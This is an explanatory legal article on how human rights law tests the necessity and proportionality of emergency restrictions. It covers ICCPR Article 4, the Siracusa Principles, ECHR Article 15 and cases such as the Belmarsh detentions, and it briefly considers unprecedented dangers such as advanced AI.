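# Necessity and proportionality tests for restricting rights in emergencies

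## How human rights law allows rights to be restricted

Necessity and proportionality are the two main tests that courts and human rights bodies apply when a government restricts people's rights to avert a danger. Roughly, a restriction passes if it meets a real need, goes no further than that need requires, and provides enough protection to justify the lost liberty. The tests apply in ordinary times, for example when a health ministry quarantines travellers, and a stricter version applies when a government declares an emergency and suspends part of its treaty obligations.

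The necessity and proportionality tests developed in response to wars, insurgencies, riots and epidemics. Governments now also hear warnings about disasters that would be enormous but have never occurred. The main current example is a disaster caused by advanced artificial intelligence. It is unclear whether the tests are adequate for such dangers, and any answer has to start from existing law.

### The treaties and their interpreters

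The worldwide treaty on the subject is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), known as the ICCPR or the Covenant. It covers life, freedom from torture, personal liberty, fair trial, movement, religion, expression, assembly and the vote, among other rights. It binds the 175 states that have joined it (International Court of Justice, 2026).

The Human Rights Committee supervises how states apply the Covenant. States elect its eighteen members, who serve in a personal capacity. The Committee studies the reports that states must file on their own conduct, and it writes general comments explaining to all the parties how it interprets an article. It also hears complaints from individuals, but only against states that have joined a separate agreement, the Optional Protocol. Its decisions on those complaints are called "views".

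None of this output binds a state as a court judgment would. The Human Rights Committee conceded in *General Comment No 33* (2008) that it does not act as a judicial body as such when it hears complaints. But it described its views on those complaints as "an authoritative determination" and argued that states must cooperate with it in good faith. It also acknowledged that some states had rejected its views in whole or in part.

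The Committee's account of its own authority is more credible because the International Court of Justice has partly endorsed it. In its judgment on the expulsion of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, from what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the International Court of Justice (2010) held that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's reading of the Covenant, though it was "in no way obliged" to follow it. The judges wanted the law to be clear and consistent, both for the people who hold the rights and for the states that must respect them. The Court repeated this position in May 2026, in an advisory opinion on the right to strike, and extended it to the supervisory bodies of the International Labour Organization. Advisory opinions do not bind states either (UN News, 2026), and four of the fourteen judges voted against this one. One of them, Judge Xue Hanqin,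 objected that the majority had strayed from the treaty's text and drafting history into advocacy.

National courts vary a good deal in how they treat UN treaty bodies' interpretations. The legal scholar Machiko Kanetake, who collected domestic cases on the subject, found that judges accept these interpretations very selectively and sometimes contest them. A former Committee member argues in *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights* that members contribute most by spelling out what the rights mean in a credible, professional way. If so, much of a general comment's influence depends on how well the Committee has argued it.

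Europe has a stronger arrangement because the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), better known as the European Convention on Human Rights, has its own court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. States agree to follow the Court's final judgments in cases to which they are parties. A judgment against one state does not formally bind the others, but they can expect the Court to reason the same way in similar cases. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), prepared by the Court's staff, summarises its case law on emergencies but does not bind the Court.

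The European Court of Human Rights leaves national authorities some latitude, called the *margin of appreciation*. This margin is wide both on whether an emergency exists and on what a state must do to overcome it. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), a case about emergency measures in Northern Ireland, the Court reasoned that officials in "direct and continuous contact with the pressing needs of the moment" are in principle better placed than an international judge to decide these questions. The Court can still rule that a state went too far.

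### Limiting a right and suspending it

A government can restrict a right under the Covenant in two ways. It can impose a *limitation*, which the right's own wording allows at any time if the restriction is lawful and necessary for a listed aim. Or it can make a *derogation*, a temporary, declared suspension of part of its obligations during a public emergency. Not every right can be restricted in both ways.

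Governments may limit some rights, such as freedom of movement, at any time. Under Article 12 of the Covenant, a state may restrict movement by law when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. Article 19 allows restrictions on freedom of expression on similar grounds. A government that closes the roads around a town with a cholera outbreak can rely on Article 12 without proclaiming an emergency or notifying other states.

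Other rights have no list of permitted grounds for restriction. Under Article 9, the authorities must bring anyone they arrest on a criminal charge promptly before a judge, and the article makes no exception for security or health. A government that wants to hold suspects for longer than "promptly" allows must derogate from the article. Governments cannot derogate from some rights at all, such as freedom from torture.

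States may restrict some rights that they may never suspend. Article 18, which protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, is non-derogable, meaning that the Covenant forbids states to suspend it even in an emergency. Yet its third paragraph permits restrictions on *manifesting* a religion if the law provides for them and they are necessary to protect public safety, order, health or morals, or the fundamental rights of others. During an epidemic, a government may therefore cap attendance at religious services if it can show that the cap is necessary to protect health. It must meet the same test as in normal times, and it cannot rely on national security, which is a ground for restriction in Articles 12 and 19 but not in Article 18.

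The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) draws the general lesson from this example: whether a state may restrict a right and whether it may derogate from it are independent questions. A right is absolute only if it allows no justified interference at all, as with torture. The four possible combinations look like this:

| Right in the Covenant | Limitation for listed aims at any time? | Derogation in an emergency? |
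|---|---|---|
| Freedom of movement (Article 12) | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt appearance before a judge (Article 9) | No | Yes |
| Manifesting a religion (Article 18) | Yes | No |
| Freedom from torture (Article 7) | No | No |

When governments could either limit a right or derogate from it, they should normally try limitation first. The Human Rights Committee considers that the ordinary power to restrict movement or assembly will generally be enough in a natural catastrophe, a violent mass demonstration or a major industrial accident. The European Court of Human Rights likewise asks first whether a measure is justified under the ordinary articles, and considers the derogation only if it is not. Much emergency action is therefore judged by the peacetime tests. In *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), a challenge to a general COVID-19 lockdown, the Court did not examine Romania's derogation. Romania had derogated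 from freedom of movement, but the applicant complained only under the right to liberty, which the Court found did not apply.

### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of the Covenant sets out the rules on derogation, with most of the conditions in its first paragraph. A state may depart from its obligations under the Covenant only during a "public emergency which threatens the life of the nation" that it has officially proclaimed, and only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". Its measures must be consistent with its other obligations under international law and must not discriminate "solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin". That list is shorter than the one in the Covenant's general ban on discrimination, which also names political opinion and national origin. As a result, a state at war may have more room to treat foreign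 nationals differently, although the Human Rights Committee holds that some elements of non-discrimination apply in every emergency.

Article 4(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists the articles from which no state may derogate. Article 4(3) requires a derogating state to immediately inform the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has derogated from and why. The state must notify them again when the derogation ends.

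The Human Rights Committee treats proclamation of a state of emergency as essential to the rule of law, because it obliges a government to follow its own constitution's rules on emergency powers when it is most tempted to ignore them. Notification lets other states and the Committee check what the government is doing. But the Committee has complained that some governments never notified anyone, and that it sometimes learned of a state of emergency only by chance, while reading a state's periodic report.

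The drafters of Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights worked from an early UN draft of what became Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They kept the requirements that the emergency threaten the life of the nation, that measures be "strictly required" and that states respect their other international obligations. Article 15 differs in that it refers explicitly to war, does not mention official proclamation, and omits freedom of religion from its shorter list of non-derogable rights. The American Convention on Human Rights also has a derogation clause, but the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights does not.

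### The Siracusa Principles and General Comment 29

Neither the Covenant nor the European Convention defines "necessary" or "strictly required". For the Covenant, most of the explanation of these words comes from two later documents, which differ in status.

In the spring of 1984, the American Association for the International Commission of Jurists convened 31 experts in international law at Siracusa, Sicily. The Association published the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* in April 1985. Its president, William J. Butler, wrote in the introductory note that the meeting was prompted by governments' long use of unwarranted declarations of martial law or emergency to repress their people, very often on the pretext of a threat to the nation. The experts wanted to clarify when the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows governments to restrict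 rights.

The distinguished lawyers who took part believed that their text reflected international law as it stood, apart from some recommendations that they marked with "should" instead of "shall". The United Nations Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) circulated at the UN as an annex with an official document number, but this did not amount to adoption. No state negotiated or ratified the Principles, so they have only persuasive force.

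States have more reason to heed General Comment 29 than the Siracusa Principles, which 31 experts drew up, because it comes from the Human Rights Committee, the body that the Covenant established. Neither text is binding. The Committee issued the comment in 2001 to replace one from 1981 and to help states meet the requirements of Article 4. Its notes cite nine countries, including Peru, Israel and the United Kingdom, where the Committee had already raised concerns between 1992 and 1998 about derogations, or laws permitting them, in situations that Article 4 does not cover. The Committee also lists the Siracusa Principles in a note, among earlier efforts to identify the rights that apply in all circumstances. The two texts agree on several points, including the preference for ordinary limitations over derogation. A lawyer can rely on these shared points more safely than on those found only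 in the Siracusa Principles.

### Principles 10 to 12: the test for ordinary limitations

Suppose a government bans people from leaving a region where an infectious disease is spreading. Article 12 permits this only if it is "necessary", and Principle 10 of the Siracusa Principles lists four requirements a restriction must meet to count as necessary.

The ban must rest on a ground that the relevant article recognises. Article 12 lists public health, so this requirement is easy to meet here, but finding a ground can be harder in other cases. The experts read national security narrowly, as protection of the nation's existence, territory or political independence against force or the threat of force. A government that fears an accident rather than an attack would more naturally invoke public safety, which the experts define as protection against danger to life, physical integrity or property.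 But public safety is listed only in the articles on religion, assembly and association. To restrict movement or expression, the government would have to argue from public order, public health or the rights of others.

The ban must also respond to a "pressing public or social need", so administrative convenience is not enough. It must pursue a legitimate aim. This differs from the first requirement because a recognised ground is a general category, while the aim is what officials are trying to achieve in the particular case. If they imposed the ban to keep opposition supporters away from the capital, it fails even though the disease is real. Finally, the ban must be proportionate to its aim. The experts required any assessment of necessity to rest on objective considerations, but they offered no scale for measuring proportionality. Constitutional courts have since developed a staged test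 for it.

Under Principle 11, a state may use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires. If testing passengers at the railway station would contain the disease as well as a travel ban would, the state must lift the ban. Constitutional courts often use "necessity" only for this requirement, whereas "necessary" in the treaties also covers everything in Principle 10.

Principle 12 requires the state to justify a restriction, so the would-be traveller does not have to prove that the ban is useless. Diallo's case shows what this can mean in practice, although it concerned the rules on expelling foreigners and not an ordinary limitation clause. The Congolese government had expelled him without letting him put his case, citing "compelling reasons of national security". The International Court of Justice held that a state cannot be the sole judge of such reasons. It must demonstrate that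 they existed, or at least that one could reasonably have concluded at the time that they did. The government lost on this point because it offered no tangible information. The test is still generous to governments, since a state that acted on a reasonable belief need not prove that the danger was real.

### Dangers that have never happened

The Committee's examples of emergencies were a natural catastrophe, a violent demonstration and an industrial accident. Such events leave evidence, so a judge can ask how many people have died, which districts are affected and whether the trouble is spreading, and compare the answers with what the government did.

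A government might want to forbid a line of research because some scientists believe it could kill millions of people, though none of them can state the probability. Finding a recognised ground for the ban might not be hard, but it is much less clear whether the need is pressing, or whether judges should weigh the ban against the full size of the disaster or some discounted version of it. To choose the least restrictive measure, the government must know roughly how well each alternative would work, and none has been tried against such a disaster. The state carries the burden of proof and may have little to offer except a disagreement among experts. Even the case for a margin of appreciation looks weaker than usual, because it rests on officials' closeness to events and the feared disaster has not happened.

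Courts could require evidence that similar disasters have happened before, but governments then could not lawfully act to prevent a disaster that would be catastrophic the first time. If courts instead let the size of the feared harm make up for missing evidence, the burden of proof would mean very little, because a government can always describe a catastrophe large enough to outweigh the right. The experts met in Siracusa because governments had misused alleged threats to the nation.

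## When a danger counts as a public emergency

A derogation fails if there is no "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and courts then judge the government's measures by the peacetime rules. Neither the Covenant nor the European Convention defines the phrase. Judges and experts worked out its meaning largely from cases about armed groups and a military coup, so that meaning does not always fit a danger that is global, gradual or entirely new.

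### *Lawless*, the Greek case and Siracusa

In *Lawless v. Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights defined a public emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the "organised life of the community" that makes up the state. In July 1957, during a campaign by the Irish Republican Army, the Irish government had derogated from the right to liberty so that it could detain people without charge or trial. It held a man named Lawless until December. The Court accepted that Ireland faced a public emergency because a secret army was using violence on Irish territory, its operations across the border were endangering relations with the United Kingdom, and terrorist activity had increased alarmingly since the autumn of 1956.

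The Court applied the definition generously. It acknowledged that public institutions were still working more or less normally. Lord Bingham, in his leading opinion in the House of Lords' *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), described the IRA's activity in those years as very low-level. He suggested that the outcome might reflect the latitude the Court allows governments, or the fact that Lawless could have been released if he had promised to obey the law.

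The next definition came from the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before they could reach the Court. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands had brought *The Greek Case* against the military government that took power in Athens in 1967. In its report of 1969, the Commission listed four features of a qualifying emergency:

- It is actual or imminent.
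- Its effects involve the whole nation.
- It threatens the continuance of the organised life of the community.
- It is exceptional, in that the ordinary restrictions allowed for public safety, health and order are plainly inadequate.

Neither treaty requires the danger to be imminent. Lord Hope, a judge in the House of Lords, pointed out that the Commission took the word from the French text of *Lawless*. The European Court of Human Rights has since loosened the requirement that the whole nation be involved, accepting emergencies confined to Northern Ireland and to south-east Turkey.

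The Siracusa Principles give the fullest definition of a public emergency under the Covenant. Under Principle 39, the danger must be exceptional and actual or imminent, and it must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory. It must also threaten the physical integrity of the population, the state's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of the institutions that protect rights. Principle 40 excludes internal unrest that is not a grave and imminent threat to the nation's life, and Principle 41 excludes economic difficulties on their own.

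### Global, gradual and unprecedented dangers

A danger to the whole world is also a danger to each nation in it, so a global risk easily meets the requirement of scale. Governments that share a danger may still disagree about whether to declare an emergency. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found it striking that only the United Kingdom had derogated in response to al-Qaeda, but held that each government could make its own assessment. During COVID-19, only ten European states had derogated by September 2020, although *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wallace, 2020) describes the pandemic as a textbook case for derogation.

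The largest disasters usually also meet the severity requirement. Under Principle 39, a threat to people's physical integrity is enough, even if the government would survive. The *Lawless* definition is narrower on its face because it refers to the organised life of the community, but a disaster that killed a large part of the population would satisfy both.

Gradual dangers have difficulty meeting the requirement that ordinary restrictions be plainly inadequate. Officials who foresee a harm decades ahead usually have time to pass laws under the limitation clauses, and they cannot justify derogating while such laws would still work. By the time ordinary laws have become inadequate, it may be too late to prevent the harm. If the harm would come through the economy, for example by slowly destroying most people's livelihoods, Principle 41 would also require a government to show that lives or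 institutions were at stake.

Imminence is the hardest requirement to prove for an unprecedented danger. The Irish government could point to a rising number of attacks, but there is no such record for a type of disaster that has never happened. Courts have rarely had occasion to say what evidence could take the place of past events. They came closest in the litigation over Belmarsh, a prison in London.

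### The Belmarsh detentions

Two earlier rulings had limited what the British government could do with foreign terrorism suspects. In 1984 an English court held that the authorities could detain a foreigner for deportation only for as long as the deportation reasonably required. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights held that the United Kingdom could not deport anyone, however dangerous, to a country where they faced a real risk of torture. If a suspect faced that risk and prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge him, the government could neither deport him nor keep him detained.

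After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British government derogated from the right to liberty and asked Parliament for a power to detain foreigners suspected of terrorism indefinitely. Parliament passed the 125-clause bill in two weeks. The Home Secretary, the minister responsible for internal security, could certify for detention any foreigner he reasonably suspected of being a terrorist and believed to be a risk to national security. The authorities detained sixteen people under this power, most of them in Belmarsh prison. The detainees were free to go if they left the country, and two did, one to Morocco and the other to France. Most stayed in prison because they feared ill-treatment in any country that would take them.

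The detainees first went to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal that could examine secret intelligence. In July 2002 it ruled that there was a public emergency but that the derogation was unlawful because it discriminated against foreigners. Three months later the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on discrimination, reasoning that foreigners with no right to remain in the country were not in a comparable position to British suspects.

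On 16 December 2004, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled for the detainees. Eight of the nine judges left SIAC's finding of an emergency in place, but a majority held that the detention was disproportionate and discriminatory. In 2009, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed with the majority on both the emergency and the detention.

### What the life of a nation is

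Lord Hoffmann was the only judge to find that there was no emergency. He accepted that terrorists were probably planning serious attacks on the United Kingdom, despite the recent failure of intelligence about Iraqi weapons, but he denied that such attacks would threaten the life of the nation. He saw a nation as a community with institutions and values that last for generations, and he distinguished its life from the lives of its people. The Spanish Armada and Nazi Germany had threatened that life because they would have imposed foreign rule. "Whether we would survive Hitler hung in the balance," he wrote, but he had no doubt that the country would survive al-Qaeda.

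Lord Hoffmann concluded that the real threat to the nation came "not from terrorism but from laws such as these". He accepted that terrorism in Northern Ireland had met his test, because a campaign of violence threatened the fabric of a divided society. He declined to rest his decision on discrimination, since that might suggest that the government could fix the defect by locking up British citizens too.

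The European Court of Human Rights rejected Lord Hoffmann's reading as too narrow. In earlier cases, it had found emergencies when state institutions were in much less danger than he required, and it had considered a much broader range of factors.

The disagreement matters for disasters of middling size. An attack or accident that killed several thousand people could count as an emergency under the Strasbourg judges' test but not under Lord Hoffmann's. A catastrophe that would bring down the government or kill most of the population meets both tests. A government that fears such a catastrophe will still have to defend its evidence and its timing.

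### Whether a danger must be imminent

The detainees argued that no attack was imminent, and they could quote the government's own statements. In October 2001 ministers had said there was no immediate intelligence of a specific threat to the United Kingdom, and the following March the government said it would be wrong to claim evidence of a particular threat. The Attorney General replied for the government that an atrocity was imminent if it might come at any time without warning and had been credibly threatened by a group with a proven will and capacity to carry it out.

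Lord Hope distinguished two emergencies. He thought the threat of attacks was already an emergency because the consequences would be so appalling. An actual attack would create a graver emergency, but he did not consider that one imminent yet. He added that nobody might ever be able to identify the moment it became imminent, since terrorists give no warning.

The Strasbourg judges essentially adopted the Attorney General's position. They did not criticise the authorities for fearing that an attack was "imminent" in the sense that one could happen at any time, and held that a state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike" before acting.

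This is hard to reconcile with Principle 54 of the Siracusa Principles, which requires every emergency measure to address an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger" and rules out measures imposed merely because of "an apprehension of potential danger". Ministers who admit that they know of no particular threat seem to have only an apprehension of this kind.

The word "merely" allows a partial reconciliation. Al-Qaeda had just killed thousands of people in the United States, its leader had threatened the United Kingdom specifically, and the government had intelligence that terrorist organisations had links there. The government was therefore acting on more than a general fear. On this reading, the Strasbourg judges relaxed the requirement about timing but still expected good evidence that the threat was real.

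There is still some conflict over what "imminent" means. In *Lawless* the Court pointed to a fatal ambush a few days before a date in July on which unrest was especially likely, so the danger was imminent in the usual sense of being close. In *A. and Others* the danger was imminent because nobody could exclude it at any given moment. If that is all the word means, nearly every serious hazard that strikes without warning, such as an earthquake, is imminent, and the only real constraint is how credible the threat is. A government that derogates from both the European Convention and the ICCPR, as the United Kingdom did, cannot assume that the Human Rights Committee will accept the European Court's interpretation.

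*A. and Others* also helps less with unprecedented dangers than the remark about waiting for disaster suggests. Al-Qaeda had not yet attacked in Britain when the government derogated, but its attacks on New York and Washington had shown what it could do. If the feared disaster has never happened anywhere, a government has no such evidence. It would have to persuade judges by other means, such as a well-supported account of how the disaster would happen, and the case does not settle how probable that account would have to be.

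### The evidence available at the time

Judges usually hear these cases years after a government has acted, when they know whether the disaster happened. The Strasbourg Court therefore looks mainly at the facts known when the state derogated. It may also consider later information, and in *A. and Others* it cited the London bombings of July 2005 as proof that the danger had been real.

The rule protects governments that act on a reasonable fear that turns out to be unfounded. Lord Bingham justified it in 2004 by reasoning that ministers had to predict what people around the world might do to decide whether there was an emergency, and that such a prediction is not unreasonable just because the expected event never occurs. He thought it would have been irresponsible for the government not to err, if at all, on the side of safety.

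This reasoning suits low-probability disasters, because even when a warning is justified, the disaster will probably not happen. But the rule also requires a government to have its evidence when it derogates, so it cannot act on a hunch and rely on later research to justify the decision.

### Why the detention failed

The judges accepted that there was an emergency, but they could still ask whether indefinite detention was a fair and rational response to it. Lord Bingham treated the existence of an emergency as a largely political question, on which courts should give great weight to the views of ministers and Parliament, but he saw the lawfulness of the detention as much more a matter for judges. He rejected the Attorney General's argument that it was undemocratic for judges to second-guess elected politicians on security, because Parliament, in passing the Human Rights Act, had told the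 courts to review such measures.

The main flaw was that the detention power applied only to foreigners. SIAC had found that the threat came from British citizens as well, and intelligence estimates suggested that more than a thousand people from the United Kingdom had attended training camps in Afghanistan in five years. The government had dealt with the British suspects by other means. Lord Nicholls found it difficult to see how the circumstances could be extreme enough to justify indefinite detention when lesser steps were apparently sufficient for citizens who posed a similar risk. The detainees were also free to leave the country, which was hard to explain if they were as dangerous as the government believed, because a suspect could have continued plotting from France.

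The government pointed out that Article 4 of the Covenant does not list nationality among the forbidden grounds of discrimination. Lord Bingham replied that Articles 2 and 26, the Covenant's general guarantees of equal treatment, do cover nationality, and that the United Kingdom had not derogated from them. The detention therefore breached the country's other international obligations, and the European Convention does not permit derogations that breach such obligations.

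In Strasbourg, the government argued that foreigners were the most serious source of the threat and that detaining British Muslims could have helped extremists to recruit. The Court found no persuasive evidence for either claim. It concluded that because the government had used an immigration measure to address a security problem, it had failed to deal with the problem properly and had placed the whole burden of indefinite detention on one group. The Court found violations of the right to liberty for nine of the eleven applicants. The other two had left the country within three months, and the Court accepted that their short detention was part of a genuine effort to deport them.

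The detainees' win in the House of Lords did not free anyone immediately, because British courts can declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down. The remaining detainees stayed in custody until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the detention power with control orders. These imposed restrictions such as curfews and electronic tags, and applied to both British and foreign suspects.

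### Emergencies that judges rejected

Governments sometimes fail to establish that an emergency exists. The Greek military government cited internal dangers to public order and the security of the state, but the European Commission of Human Rights found that the evidence did not show a public emergency. According to the Court's guide to Article 15, the parties in the Greek case disputed this point in detail, whereas nobody contested the existence of an emergency in the cases about Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey. The Strasbourg bodies' apparent generosity to governments may therefore partly reflect what applicants chose to argue.

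The European Court of Human Rights case *Dareskizb Ltd v. Armenia* (2021) arose from Armenia's presidential election of February 2008. Supporters of the losing candidate demonstrated in Yerevan, the capital, for nine days, sometimes in the tens of thousands. Early on 1 March, police cleared their main square by force. Clashes spread through the nearby streets, some demonstrators burned vehicles and threw petrol bombs, and ten people died. That night the president declared a twenty-day state of emergency and allowed the media to report only official information on domestic affairs. The disorder ended within hours, but over the next two weeks security officers twice stopped an opposition newspaper from printing.

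The European Court of Human Rights held that the Armenian government had not shown convincingly that the demonstrations threatened the life of the nation. According to Strasbourg Observers (2021), a blog about the Court, the judges gave weight to the police's unjustified and excessive force against a protest that had begun peacefully. The government had helped to create the crisis it cited. In September 2025, in *Farmanyan and Others v. Armenia*, the Court also found violations of the right to life in connection with deaths during the protests, including in how the authorities investigated them.

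The number of local deaths cannot explain the different results, because ten people had died in Yerevan, while al-Qaeda had killed nobody on British soil when the United Kingdom derogated. One explanation is the government's part in the violence, and another may be that the Armenian emergency served to silence political opponents. The Armenian courts had also never considered whether the emergency was justified, whereas in the Belmarsh case a tribunal had examined even the secret evidence. The Armenian administrative court said that only the Constitutional Court could review the president's decree, and the Constitutional Court said that a newspaper company had no right to request a review.

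### The argument over deference

Wallace describes the Strasbourg Court's approach to emergencies as one of "extreme deference". He argues that it has barely scrutinised the threats that governments cite, shown indifference to very long derogations and tolerated late and vague notifications. He considers this dangerous because abuse tends to accompany emergency powers. He cites an official British inquiry into five interrogation techniques that the Court later classed as inhuman treatment. The inquiry found that security forces had used some or all of them in Malaya, Kenya, Cyprus, British Guiana, Aden and Northern Ireland, and the United Kingdom had derogated for each of these places. This shows that derogation and abuse often occur together, though an insurgency could have caused both.

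The Belmarsh litigation gives Wallace's complaint some support. The House of Lords deferred to the Home Secretary, Parliament and SIAC, and the Strasbourg Court then deferred to all three and to the House of Lords. But Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had said in November 2001 that the Home Secretary had shown it no evidence of an emergency, and in 2004 it still considered the evidence presented to Parliament insufficient. The Attorney General did not ask the Law Lords to read the secret material. SIAC was the only judicial body that examined all the evidence, and every later court relied on its finding.

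There is still a good case for deference. Governments have intelligence services and expert advisers, and voters can remove ministers who exaggerate a threat. A court that wrongly denies an emergency may leave people unprotected, and it cannot undo the deaths that follow. Deference on whether an emergency exists is also less worrying if judges then examine the measures strictly, as they did in the Belmarsh case. Lord Hope left the question of whether an emergency existed mainly to the government and Parliament, but he warned that imminent emergencies arouse fear and that courts must watch carefully when a government uses one to justify overriding rights.

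The Siracusa Principles require more justification from governments. Under Principles 62 and 64, a state may proclaim an emergency only in good faith and after an objective assessment, and it bears the burden of justifying its actions. This seems the better approach when the danger is scientific. Much of the case for deferring to ministers on terrorism is that they hold secrets they cannot safely share. Evidence about a dangerous technology or a new disease is more often public, or at least available to independent experts, so a government has less excuse for asking a court to trust its judgment.

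### Emergencies with no end in sight

The Human Rights Committee holds that emergency measures must be temporary, and Principle 48 of the Siracusa Principles requires a state to end its derogation as soon as it can end the emergency. The Strasbourg Court noted in *A. and Others* that it had never explicitly adopted such a requirement and that an emergency could continue for many years. However, it considers duration when deciding whether a response is proportionate. In a 2001 decision on Northern Ireland, it promised "special vigilance" because nearly nine years had passed since the detentions it had examined in an earlier case, but it rejected the complaint.

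Wallace calculated that European derogations have lasted about four years on average. The longest, for Northern Ireland, lasted more than thirty years. Domestic emergencies can last even longer. According to *Separating Normalcy from Emergency* (Greene, 2011), Ireland was under a declared emergency from the outbreak of the Second World War until 1976, and the day after it ended the state declared another, which lasted until 1995.

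Some technological risks may never end, because people cannot unlearn how to make something dangerous. The British government faced a similar difficulty with terrorism. Its lawyers denied that an emergency could become normal, but its spokesmen would not suggest when the situation might change. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called this a "near-permanent emergency".

A permanent danger is hard to describe as exceptional, whatever its size. Derogation in response to one would be most defensible as a short-term measure while the legislature writes ordinary laws that satisfy the limitation clauses. The government could then keep restrictions on movement or expression in force for as long as they were necessary. But restrictions on rights that have no limitation clause, such as the right to appear promptly before a judge, would have to end with the derogation.

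Moving emergency powers into ordinary law also harms rights, because the restrictions can outlast the emergency. When France ended its two-year state of emergency in 2017, it wrote many of the powers into a permanent statute, including powers to close places of worship and restrict people to a particular area. Wallace argues that governments that avoid derogating can do similar damage, because courts come to accept severe restrictions as compatible with normal rights. After the Belmarsh ruling, for example, British judges held that confining someone to a home for sixteen hours a day would not usually be a deprivation of liberty by itself.

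Wallace proposes a new protocol to the European Convention that would require both regular domestic review of emergency measures and sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Governments would at least have to present their evidence again at fixed intervals, and the evidence on a risk that scientists are still investigating could change a good deal between renewals. But sunset clauses have a discouraging record. Greene notes that the British Parliament kept renewing its "temporary" terrorism law of 1974 until a new Act made the measures permanent in 2000. The United States Congress set sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005 and later made fourteen of them permanent.

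## What "strictly required" demands of each emergency measure

Both derogation clauses allow only what is "strictly required by the exigencies of the situation", so even when a government proves that an emergency exists, judges must still ask whether the crisis made each measure necessary. The Belmarsh detentions failed this test, although the court upheld the finding of an emergency.

### A separate justification for each measure

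In a concurring opinion of 1993, Judge Matscher of the European Court of Human Rights came close to the view that derogation completely suspends an article until the emergency ends. He compared a valid derogation to a temporary reservation, the statement by which a state excludes part of a treaty when it joins, and concluded that the suspended provision was "quite simply inapplicable".

The Human Rights Committee requires a state to justify its decision to derogate from an article, and also to show that the crisis requires each specific measure it takes under the derogation. Suppose a government facing an armed revolt derogates from the right to appear promptly before a judge. Even if the police need extra time to question some suspects, the government must still show why its law allows ten days when five might do, and why it needs to use that law against the people it is holding. The Committee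 concludes that no article of the Covenant becomes entirely inapplicable, however valid the derogation. This reading protects people better than one that lets a government justify everything it does later by defending the derogation once.

Principle 51 of the Siracusa Principles requires the severity, duration and geographic scope of each measure to be strictly necessary and proportionate to the threat. Ukraine, for example, limited the geographic scope of its 2015 derogation to Crimea and the eastern regions, and extended it to the whole country only in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion. A government that names only some regions in its derogation notice must keep to them. According to the case database Law and Pluralism, the European Court of Human Rights refused in *Sadak v. Turkey* (2004) to extend a derogation to territory that the notice did not mention.

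The limit on how long a measure may last tightens as a crisis fades. In *Baş v. Turkey* (2020), discussed in its guide to Article 15, the European Court of Human Rights held that it must apply the "strictly required" test more stringently as an emergency loses intensity, even if the emergency has not ended. The court also accepted that a state would be defenceless if it had to provide every possible safeguard from the first day. A government may therefore begin with a crude measure, but it has to refine it as it learns more. This suits dangers for which early evidence is poor.

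Principle 52 requires the authorities to assess individually whether each measure is necessary to deal with the specific dangers of the emergency. Under Principle 53, a measure is not strictly required if the ordinary limitation clauses would be adequate. A government that could stop an outbreak by restricting movement under Article 12 of the Covenant therefore cannot justify detaining sick people without access to a judge. It must also show how the emergency relates to the person affected. This is hard if, for example, it uses a derogation about terrorism to justify prosecuting someone for insulting the head of state.

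The Siracusa Principles subject governments' compliance with these rules to outside review. Principle 55 calls for prompt and periodic review by the legislature, which can end a measure that has outlived its purpose. Principle 56 requires an effective remedy for anyone who claims that a measure goes too far, since a parliament reviewing a detention law as a whole is unlikely to notice one mistaken detention. Under Principle 57, the judgment of the national authorities is not conclusive. The European Court of Human Rights agrees in principle, but its wide margin of appreciation gives that judgment considerable weight.

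The Human Rights Committee lets states adjust their court procedures in an emergency but requires that the remedy remain effective. The European Court of Human Rights drew a similar distinction in *Pişkin v. Turkey* (2020). After the attempted coup of 2016, Turkey introduced a simplified procedure for dismissing civil servants. The Court was prepared to accept the procedure, but held that the derogation could not excuse the Turkish courts for showing no sign of having examined the dismissed man's arguments in any depth.

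### Three detention cases

Detention cases show most clearly how judges apply the test. In *Brogan and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police had violated terrorism suspects' right to appear promptly before a judge by holding them without judicial control, in one case for four days and six hours. The British government had withdrawn an earlier derogation in 1984 and had none in force. It could either bring judges into the process or derogate, and it derogated less than a month after the judgment.

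The police arrested Patrick McBride and Peter Brannigan in Northern Ireland about two weeks later. They held McBride for 4 days, 6 hours and 25 minutes, and Brannigan for 6 days, 14 hours and 30 minutes. They interrogated Brannigan 43 times and denied him books, newspapers, writing materials, radio and television. A government minister approved extending both men's detention. In *Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the derogation by 22 votes to 4.

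The government argued that it often relied on intelligence that it could not show to a suspect or his lawyer without endangering informants. It added that a judge who approved detention on secret evidence would look like part of the prosecution, and that Northern Ireland's judges were few and already vulnerable to attack. The applicants replied that the local courts regularly handled confidential material, for example in bail hearings. The Court did not decide which argument was better. It held that its role was not to substitute its own view of the best measure for the government's, and that the government had stayed within its margin of appreciation.

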